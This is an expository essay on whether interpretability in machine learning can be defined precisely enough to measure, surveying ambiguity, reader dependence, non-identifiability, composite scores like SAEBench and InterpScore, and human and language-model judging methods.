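# Whether Interpretability Can Be Defined Precisely Enough to Measure

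## Three ways in which interpretability may be ill-defined

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. People apply the word to anything from a short list of lending rules to a language model with billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers want more interpretable models for practical reasons, such as finding errors or watching AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour. They also want to learn from the models, since one that predicts protein structures better than any person may contain knowledge that biologists lack. Since at least 2016, critics within the field have objected that nobody has defined the word well enough to support the claim that one model is more interpretable than another. If they are right, it is unclear what an interpretability score would measure.

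### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights indirectly, by choosing a training procedure that gradually adjusts them until the network produces good outputs on a large set of examples. The network computes its outputs through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. "Activation" also refers to the list of numbers that a whole layer outputs.

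A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, and researchers call that neuron monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Researchers reported many polysemantic neurons, which led to the idea that a feature often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. A layer can represent more of these patterns than it has neurons if only a few occur at once. To recover them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers also look for circuits, subsets of a network's components that together carry out one behaviour.

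An explanation is any description of what a network or one of its parts computes, such as a sentence, a diagram or a short program. Its reader is the person or model that should be able to understand it.

### Taking a network apart

Much current work tries to reverse engineer trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and then test the descriptions. If a description fails, they revise either the description or the decomposition.

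Researchers have to choose how to divide a network into parts, because the parts are not marked in advance. According to Sharkey and colleagues, single neurons and whole layers have worked poorly as parts, which is why sparse autoencoders became popular. But sparse autoencoders lose information. When Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries, GPT-4's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

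The simplest way to describe a part of a model is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The description can depend heavily on where the inputs come from. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) drew examples from different collections of text, human annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings.

A description obtained this way is a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. To validate the description, a researcher can test whether it correctly predicts the part's activation on new inputs. The researcher can also switch the part off or replace it, which is called ablation, and see whether the rest of the network changes as expected. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further with neurons that seemed to detect curves in images,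 writing simple replacements by hand and putting them into the network.

### Why a trained network has no answer key

An explanation of a trained network has no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. Researchers can test a model that recognises tumours by comparing its output for each scan with a known diagnosis. With a network's weights, they can also compute every activation exactly. A complete printout of those weights would be a correct account of the computation, but it would not help anyone understand the network. Readers want a higher-level description, and nobody wrote one before training that could serve as the ground truth.

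Knowing the task does not provide the missing description of how a network works either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People do this with simple carries. The network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

In the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Christoph Molnar concludes that there is no ground truth for interpretability in real-world data and only something like it in simulated data. For neural networks, the closest substitute is to build a network whose algorithm is known. Researchers can compile a short program directly into weights, or train a network under constraints that make chosen parts perform chosen functions. They then check whether an interpretability method recovers the algorithm. Conmy and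 colleagues (2023) tested a circuit-finding tool this way.

A network with random weights allows the opposite check, because it has learned nothing that a method could find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which standard brain-imaging statistics found regions of a dead salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in photographs of people. The paper describes a similar test in AI, which ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this with some success. The usual correction for running many tests at once removes the correlations. The classifier's result is more informative, because it shows that information about a sentence can survive a pass through random weights.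 Being able to read a property off a network's activations therefore does not show that the network computes it.

Both kinds of artificial case are better for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. A method fails if it misses a compiled program or finds a mechanism in random weights. But passing shows only that it works on a small, tidy network, and trained language models are large and full of redundancy. Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on toy models may favour methods that do not carry over. Knowing the algorithm also does not establish whether a given reader would understand it.

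### How the complaint arose

Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often called models interpretable without saying what this meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". The literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, since authors wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some wanted to be able to trust a model, while others wanted to discover causes, check fairness or give a human decision-maker useful information.

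A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. Lipton discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was right because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. Similarly, people are interpretable in the sense that they can usually give reasons for a decision, but nobody can trace the process in their brains that produced it.

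Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, described two ways that researchers evaluated their methods. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as models that use few input variables, and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it." They thought human judgement was a reasonable first test of something meant for humans. But neither approach determines whether a model that uses few variables is more interpretable than one that classifies by comparison with a few typical examples.

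Doshi-Velez and Kim's remedy was to separate evaluation into three levels. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For example, radiologists work with the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. The intermediate level keeps human subjects but simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, or try to predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. The least demanding level uses no people and scores a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level chiefly where earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks what people understand.

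Others doubted that a definition was available or worth having. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) contains the claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Because this claim concerns only universal definitions, it leaves room for exact definitions that hold for one purpose and one kind of reader. Barbiero and colleagues go on to propose a definition relative to a user.

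In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues more radically that "interpretability" and its relatives have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so no one can assess whether a technical property captures them. She also argues that the concept is often unnecessary, because people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and there may be other ways to achieve it. She concedes that the paper makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary).

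The essay *EIS II*, from a series on interpretability for engineers, illustrates Krishnan's second argument with a parable based on a real case in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, one researcher studies the network's neurons at length, but a repair based on her hypothesis backfires. Another notices that the training data has few images of Black people, adds more, and mostly fixes the problem. The shortage in the data was real, but both outcomes are invented, so the parable is not evidence for the argument. A reader commented that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything a gorilla.

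Krishnan's advice to measure the goal behind interpretability, such as fairness, works best when that goal can be tested directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when it can't. If a bank could write down everything it meant by a fair decision, it could test for fairness without explanations. People ask for explanations when they suspect that their list of tests is incomplete, and in those cases Krishnan's advice is hard to follow.

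A decade after Lipton, the complaint is still current. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 77% as proposing new methods and only 11% as giving any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked just 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but such errors would not easily explain so wide a gap. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

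### First charge: the word has several meanings

One of the critics' three charges is ambiguity, which was Lipton's main point. The ambiguity persists, since three papers from 2026 that try to clarify the vocabulary define the terms differently. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call a model interpretable if one can follow its structure, and explainable if one can also connect that structure to scientific knowledge. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a model interpretable if people design it from the start to be simple enough to follow, and use "explainability" for methods applied to a model after training. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such methods, distinguishes five capacities, including the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation.

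Ambiguity does not make interpretability impossible to measure. Researchers can give each meaning its own name and test, and report results under those names instead of the shared word. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests sorting the meanings by which part of a machine-learning system someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. Lipton's division of transparency into narrower properties is another way to sort them. Once the meanings are separated, a model can score well on one and badly on another without contradiction.

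### Second charge: nobody has specified the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and they acknowledge that much depends on which human. A doctor at a bedside has minutes to understand an explanation, while a scientist may have days, and expertise changes how much a person can take in at once. Lipton points out that a person cannot work through a sufficiently deep decision tree in reasonable time, so a compact neural network may be more transparent than such a tree, even though textbooks list trees among the interpretable models. Barbiero and colleagues conclude more generally that any function is interpretable in principle to some user, but not necessarily easy for every user to interpret. A statement that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

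Loudness is subjective and can still be measured, so this dependence does not by itself put interpretability beyond measurement, as some think it does. Sound pressure is a physical quantity that a microphone can register, whereas loudness is how strong a sound seems to a listener. A 100-hertz hum needs a level of roughly 64 decibels to seem as loud as a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels. To measure loudness, acousticians have listeners compare a tone with a 1,000-hertz reference tone until the two seem equally loud. The decibel level of the reference is then the other tone's loudness level in phons. A second unit, the sone, records ratios, so listeners judge a sound of two sones to be twice as loud as a sound of one sone. The international standard for equal loudness, ISO 226, specifies the listeners as well as the sounds. They are people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing, facing the source.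 An older person with hearing loss would give different answers, but this does not invalidate the scale, which is defined only for the specified listeners.

Interpretability researchers can do the same by specifying who the reader is, what the reader already knows, how much time the reader has and what the reader must do with the explanation. The reader could be a language model, so that others can repeat the test with an identical reader. These specifications do not guarantee a useful scale. Loudness has one partly because listeners with normal hearing agree closely enough for their average to be meaningful. Experiments would need to test whether readers of explanations agree that closely.

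Unlike a listener, who can hardly be mistaken about how loud a sound seems, a reader can find an explanation clear even when it describes the network wrongly. Specifying the reader therefore makes it possible to measure whether an explanation is understandable, but leaves open whether it is faithful, that is, whether it matches what the network computes.

### Third charge: several explanations may pass the same test

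Even if researchers agree on one meaning, one reader and one test of correctness, more than one explanation may pass the test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the field's deepest problem.

A toy example from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, can be adapted to show how this happens. A model receives two facts about a picture of a digit, whether it is a one and whether it is black, and outputs "even" or "not even". The record contains three cases:

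| Is it a one? | Is it black? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | even |
| no | no | even |
| yes | no | not even |

One explanation is that the model outputs "not even" for every 1. Another is that it does so only for 1s that are not black. Both are short, easy for any reader to follow, and consistent with all three cases. They predict different outputs for a black 1, which is missing from the record, so one more observation would decide between them. For real inputs, recording the output for every possible case is infeasible, since even an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30.

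Observing more inputs and outputs does not always help, however. A network may contain two pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. If a researcher removes one, the other keeps the output unchanged. An explanation that credits the first pathway and one that credits the second both pass a test of sufficiency, and no amount of data on the intact network can distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and distinguishes it from underspecification, where there is too little evidence, as in the table. It recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the class of admissible explanations, for instance by requiring them to be minimal, and overdetermination by using more targeted interventions, such as removing both pathways together.

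Either remedy might leave only one candidate explanation. If several remain, researchers can report them all and rely only on what the explanations have in common, or choose the one most useful for a stated purpose. They cannot infer from a high score that they have found the only correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation fits a model, is well-defined, but even if they are right, two different explanations can fit equally well.

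## Dividing interpretability into parts that can be measured

Giving each meaning of interpretability its own name and test works only if the narrower properties are clearer than the original concept and nobody later needs to combine the results, and neither condition is easy to meet.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton's 2016 essay made an early division between transparency, meaning how the model itself works, and explanations produced for a finished model. It then split transparency into three properties.

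A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's weights and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Later researchers usually test something weaker, whether a person can predict the output. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that someone can state. For example, one branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with blood pressure above a certain level. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

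These properties require different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can test simulatability by timing a person who works through the model's calculations, whereas algorithmic transparency requires a proof rather than a test on people. A model can also have one property without the other. The training of a linear model with 10,000 inputs is well understood, but nobody could simulate the model. A person could simulate a network with five neurons, even though its training is not well understood.

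Decomposability is the least satisfactory measure of the three, because we still have to decide whether each part can be understood, which is the same question people had about the whole model. Even in a linear model, the answer can be misleading. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age or a weak immune system.

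### The explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) divide the quality of an explanation, rather than of a model, into separate criteria. They take these criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science and use them to judge which of two competing explanations of a network a researcher should prefer. They argue that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. In the table, E stands for the explanation.

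| Virtue | What it means | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | E makes the existing data probable | probability of the data given E |
| Descriptiveness | E accounts for each observation separately | sum of the log probabilities of single observations given E |
| Co-explanation | E accounts for observations jointly | log accuracy minus descriptiveness |
| Precision | E makes narrow, risky predictions | expected log probability of the data if E is true |
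| Power | E makes narrow predictions about single observations | the same, taking observations separately |
| Unification | E ties different observations together | precision minus power |
| Prior | E fits background theory | probability of E given that theory |
| Fruitfulness | E makes new data probable | probability of later data given E |
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction | a logical test |
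| Simplicity | E is short or assumes little | number of entities, length in bits, or length of the shortest program |
| Being hard to vary | small changes make E worse | E is a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity |
| Falsifiability | E makes testable predictions | in words only |
| Nomologicity | E appeals to general laws | in words only |
| Causal-mechanistic character | E traces each step from cause to effect | in words only |

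For example, suppose an explanation gives each of two neurons a probability of 1/2 of firing on some input, but implies that they always fire together. Both then fire. Each neuron's firing has a probability of 1/2 on its own, so descriptiveness is −2 bits. The probability that both fire is also 1/2, so log accuracy is −1 bit. Co-explanation is the difference, 1 bit, which is how much the explanation's log accuracy improves by linking the two neurons.

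Eleven of the fourteen virtues have a formal definition like this, but the definitions are often hard to turn into numbers. Most of the formulas need probabilities. The explanation "this neuron detects French" contains none, so someone has to decide how often the neuron should fire on French text and how often on other text. Simplicity has three definitions, which can rank explanations differently. One depends on what counts as a single entity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede is hard to define. Another uses the length of the shortest program, which no general procedure can compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list choosing a simplicity measure as an open problem.

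Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare existing methods using a rubric with three grades rather than the formulas. The grades record how far a method takes a virtue into account, not how good its explanations turn out to be. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats the members of each group alike, yields testable claims but no causal account. Sparse autoencoders do well on falsifiability and somewhat well on co-explanation, since one dictionary has to cover every activation in a layer. But their explanations are easier to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Work on circuits does well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time.

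Compact proofs rate highest. This method turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical guarantee that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a proof that takes less computation to check. So far nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the rubric to a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, and they judge that it has seven of the fourteen virtues. They still regard it as a poor explanation because it isn't simple, fruitful or hard to vary, and they consider those virtues the most important. A researcher using the rubric therefore has to decide how much each virtue matters instead of only counting them.

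### A division that worked: interference weights

A concept much narrower than interpretability is easier to divide. The parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, communicate by adding to the numbers in a shared list called the residual stream. If thousands of features share a few hundred numbers, they overlap, and a useful connection between one pair of features creates accidental connections between others. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. They make it harder to read a network's weights like a program, because a strong connection may be only a side effect.

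*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discussed more than one definition of interference. Under one, interference is the difference between a network's weights and the "real" weights of the cleaner network it approximates. Under another, an interference weight is a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study at Anthropic, adopted the second definition. The advantage of this definition is that researchers can apply it to one weight at a time, without knowing what the cleaner network would be.

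They trained a transformer with a single layer and about 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. To obtain features, they also trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and uses a learned dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out the direct connections between tokens (words or pieces of words), positions in the text, features and possible next tokens. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", over a hundred times the number of original parameters.

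Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight *w* that feeds directly into one possible next token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is how active the source of the connection is and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if the model already considers the token almost certain or almost impossible. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when researchers remove the weight. It is negative if the model predicts better without the weight.

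For example, the largest virtual weight for the token "IN" pushes the model towards continuing with "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, and the effect it does have is harmful. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, sensible continuations such as "T" and "E" came first.

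Across the whole model, they found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so a weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful. Most weights had very little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction error, measured in nats, by only about 0.01 from roughly 3.4. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together, and only the second score could separate them.

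The study also had a disappointing result that a vaguer concept would have hidden. Researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a network sparse enough to read, but 47.6% of the virtual weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Even after excluding uncertain cases, Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of helpful weights remain in a one-layer model. They suspect that the solution is a better set of features rather than a better score.

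This definition still requires some judgement. Effectiveness varies continuously, with no gap between relevant and irrelevant weights, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The choice matters a great deal, because about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but accounting for 99% takes 13.6% of the weights. The definition also assumes that the features at both ends of a connection are interpretable, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of theirs are polysemantic. They measured interference but left open whether a reader would understand the features.

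### Whether the parts rise and fall together

The choice of interpretability measures, and how researchers combine them, matters mainly when the measures rank things differently. Sparse autoencoders offer a good test of whether they do, because researchers have trained many versions and scored them in many ways. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Some measures assess how well an autoencoder reconstructs the original activations. Others assess whether a language model can describe individual dictionary entries, whether single entries match known concepts, and whether different concepts have separate entries.

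The measures often gave different results. At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together in nested dictionaries, came first on five of the eight measures but reconstructed activations less well than some other types. Larger dictionaries generally improved both reconstruction and the language model's descriptions, but they worsened absorption, in which an entry for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, an entry for words beginning with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that combining the measures into a single score would not be meaningful, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide such trade-offs.

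When two measures disagree, they may be measuring different properties, or one of them may be faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found evidence of both noise and faults in the benchmark, which Chanin had helped to write. Rankings from different measures correlated moderately (0.44) for four deliberately different autoencoders and hardly at all (0.08) for four similar ones. Much of the disagreement about the similar ones is probably noise, because on several measures the top-ranked design changed when Chanin repeated the training from a different random starting point.

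Two measures of whether concepts have separate entries did worse. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also built artificial data with known features, so the ideal autoencoder was known too. One of the two measures, at its standard setting, ranked this ideal below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. The Matryoshka type had come first on five measures, including these two, so its lead now rests on less evidence.

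### Putting the parts back together

Despite such warnings, people who have to choose between models or components often want a single number. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, proposes one for individual neurons. It studied ten neurons in CLIP, a model that links images with text, each of which seemed to detect one concept, such as fire or sailing boats. The proposed InterpScore is the plain average of four components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

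- Selectivity is how reliably images of the concept activate the neuron more than other images do.
- Causal impact is how much the model's output changes when the experimenter switches the neuron off or doubles its activation.
- Robustness is how steady the neuron's activation stays when the experimenter adds noise to an image, scrambles it or alters it to fool the model.
- Human recognisability is the share of images strongly activating the neuron in which people recognise the concept. These include artificial images generated to activate it as much as possible.

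Bocini chose neurons already known to be selective, so selectivity was close to 1 for all ten, with a standard deviation of about 0.00023. The composite had a standard deviation of about 0.07, which Bocini presents as evidence that it reveals differences that selectivity misses. But averaging selectivity with a random number would also have spread the neurons out more, so the greater spread does not show that the composite measures interpretability. Bocini also reports that the composite without its human component tracks human recognisability, but the correlation was only 0.33, and with ten neurons it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

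The four components have equal weights, but some affect the composite score much more than others. A component that is nearly the same for every neuron does little to change their ranking. In Bocini's figures, human recognisability accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the composite and robustness for nearly all the rest, while causal impact contributes almost nothing. The neuron for Arabic writing ranks seventh out of ten on the full score, because people recognised the concept in only a quarter of its images, but it ranks first on the average of the other three components. Whether it counts as the most interpretable of the ten or one of the least therefore depends on how much weight a researcher gives to human recognition, and measuring the neuron cannot determine that weight.

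Bocini calls equal weighting a "pragmatic default" and recommends reporting the four components alongside the composite. Researchers who want to avoid weights can rank one neuron above another only when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This rule requires less judgement, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it could not rank the Arabic neuron against the sailing-boat neuron, because the first does better on robustness and the second on recognition.

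### Construct validity

To doubt whether InterpScore measures interpretability is to doubt its construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The idea comes from psychology. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a test needs evidence of construct validity whenever people interpret it as measuring a quality they cannot measure directly. Intelligence and mathematical ability are examples of such qualities. AI benchmarks often lack this evidence. According to a review by Bean and colleagues, cited in *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half of the benchmarks examined relied on a contested definition or had no definition.

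Dividing interpretability into parts does not remove the need for construct validity, because each part's measure must still capture what the part's name implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model designed to be interpretable and sensibly scores it on several separate properties. One is how independent the model's known concepts are of the rest of its internal representation. But the developers had trained the model to improve this same quantity, so a good score shows that the training worked but does not show whether independence in this sense makes the model easier to understand.

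Comparing a measure with people's perceptions provides more direct evidence. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of concept clarity, polysemanticity, concept similarity and concept redundancy, and describes user studies to check the first three against human perception. The type of comparison also matters, because a measure can have a small average error and still rank items in the wrong order. For example, people might give two items clarity scores of 0.50 and 0.52, while an automatic measure gives them 0.52 and 0.50. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports this kind of failure in trained models and concludes that average error is a poor proxy for interpretability.

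Validating every part of a composite score would still not validate its weights. Researchers could choose weights so that the composite best predicts some outcome, such as how quickly engineers find a fault, but this would support the weights only for that outcome. A composite designed for engineers might serve regulators badly, because how much each part matters depends on what the score is for.

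### Concepts that may be too unsettled to divide

A more basic objection to this strategy is that researchers need at least a rough idea of what a concept covers before they can divide it, and for some concepts in the field they may not have one yet. "Circuit" may be one such concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three criteria from Wang and colleagues (2023) for a good circuit. It should behave like the full network on the task, it should still do so when researchers remove the same components from both, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. Each criterion has a formula, but a circuit cannot always satisfy all three. Two groups that prioritise different criteria could therefore pick out different components and both claim to have found the circuit. On this view, precise scores only hide the fact that researchers have not agreed on what they are looking for.

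The reply is that people often find out what they mean by something by trying to measure it. The third criterion illustrates this. Some networks contain backup components that do nothing until the main ones fail. If "unnecessary" meant that removing a component on its own makes no difference, every backup would count as unnecessary. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula, what matters is whether removing the component would make a difference after some others had been removed, so a backup can belong to the circuit. Anyone writing a test has to decide how to treat backups, a question that is easy to overlook when using the word loosely. Turner and colleagues similarly regard their own scores as a way to recognise a better set of features once someone finds it.

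The reply has a limit, because a bad measure can also lead researchers to settle on the wrong definition of a concept. Chanin describes how research on sparse autoencoders advances through small design changes, with later work building on whichever version scored best. If the score is faulty, the errors accumulate. But Chanin found faults without first defining an ideal autoencoder for a real language model, by checking whether a score stayed the same on a repeat run, improved with training and identified the right answer in artificial data. A measure can pass all these checks and still capture the wrong property, but researchers can discard one that fails them before they agree on a definition.

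## Scores given by human and machine judges

Most interpretability scores come from a human or language-model judge. Some judges rate how clear an explanation seems. More often, experimenters give the judge a task that should be easier with a good explanation, such as predicting what a network will do. They can then check the predictions against the network's actual behaviour, even though nobody has a correct explanation to compare with.

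### Asking people to predict a model

In a forward-simulation task, a person sees an input, along with the model or an explanation of the model, and predicts the output. In a counterfactual task, the person knows the output for one input and predicts what will happen to it if the input changes.

Slack and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave people both kinds of task. The models were decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when a model's calculation involved more operations. Slack and colleagues treat people's ability to do these tasks with a model as a minimum standard for calling its individual predictions interpretable.

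Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested one kind of explanation, a list of if-then rules. They varied its length, how often it repeated terms, and how many new concepts it defined. Participants predicted an output, checked a suggested output, or decided whether a change to the input would alter the output. New concepts affected their performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks.

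Participants in these experiments could see the rules or calculations and could reach the right answer with enough patience, so the scores mainly measured how laborious a model was to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a model that is easy to follow also helps people make decisions. They had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The models behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see the calculation. People who saw a calculation with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. People who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.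 High simulatability therefore does not guarantee that people will oversee a model well.

These scores also need a baseline. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. They picked correctly 54.8% of the time even when the explanations were random, so a real explanation has to beat that figure rather than 50%. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions and found clear benefits in only a few cases. For example, a method that showed a similar past case helped with counterfactual questions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

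Researchers now run the same comparison with language models as the predictors. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, another model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how that model will answer it. It then guesses again after seeing an explanation of the original answer. The explanation gets credit only for the improvement, since a well-informed predictor might have guessed correctly without the explanation.

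### Matching images to a unit

The usual task for units in image networks uses only images, with no verbal description. A participant sees some images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. Such experiments are expensive; an earlier one cost about $12,000 and covered only 767 units in nine models.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a formula. It relies on DreamSim, a program that estimates how alike two images look to people. For a new image *q*, let *d*(*q*) be its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

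*p* = σ(*c* × [*d*(*q*₊) − *d*(*q*₋)]),

where *q*₊ is the new image that really does activate the unit more, *q*₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the constant *c* using 5% of the units that already had human scores. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of images.

The automated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human scores across models and 0.80 across single units. Human answers are noisy, so even a perfect formula would reach only about 0.82 on single units. Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which they predicted the results in advance. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and ran the task with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.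 The formula required little enough computation to apply to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

The formula's success also shows that the task can be solved by matching appearances, without any concept of what the unit detects, and people may be solving it the same way. Another weakness is that the new images come from the extremes of the unit's range, so a unit can score well even if nobody could explain its moderate activations.

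### Describing units in words and testing the descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later scores for language models build on. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts, record the neuron's activation on each token, and rescale the activations to run from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 some of the passages with the strongest activations, with the number for each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
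3. Give a language model only the description and some other passages, and have it predict the number for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a later version in detail. This version takes one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and selects the 20 with the strongest activations. A model writes the description from five of these. The scoring step uses another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

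If a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. The prediction missed the weak activation, but the correlation is still high because one large value dominates the calculation. This makes it easier for descriptions that cover only a neuron's strongest activations to get high scores.

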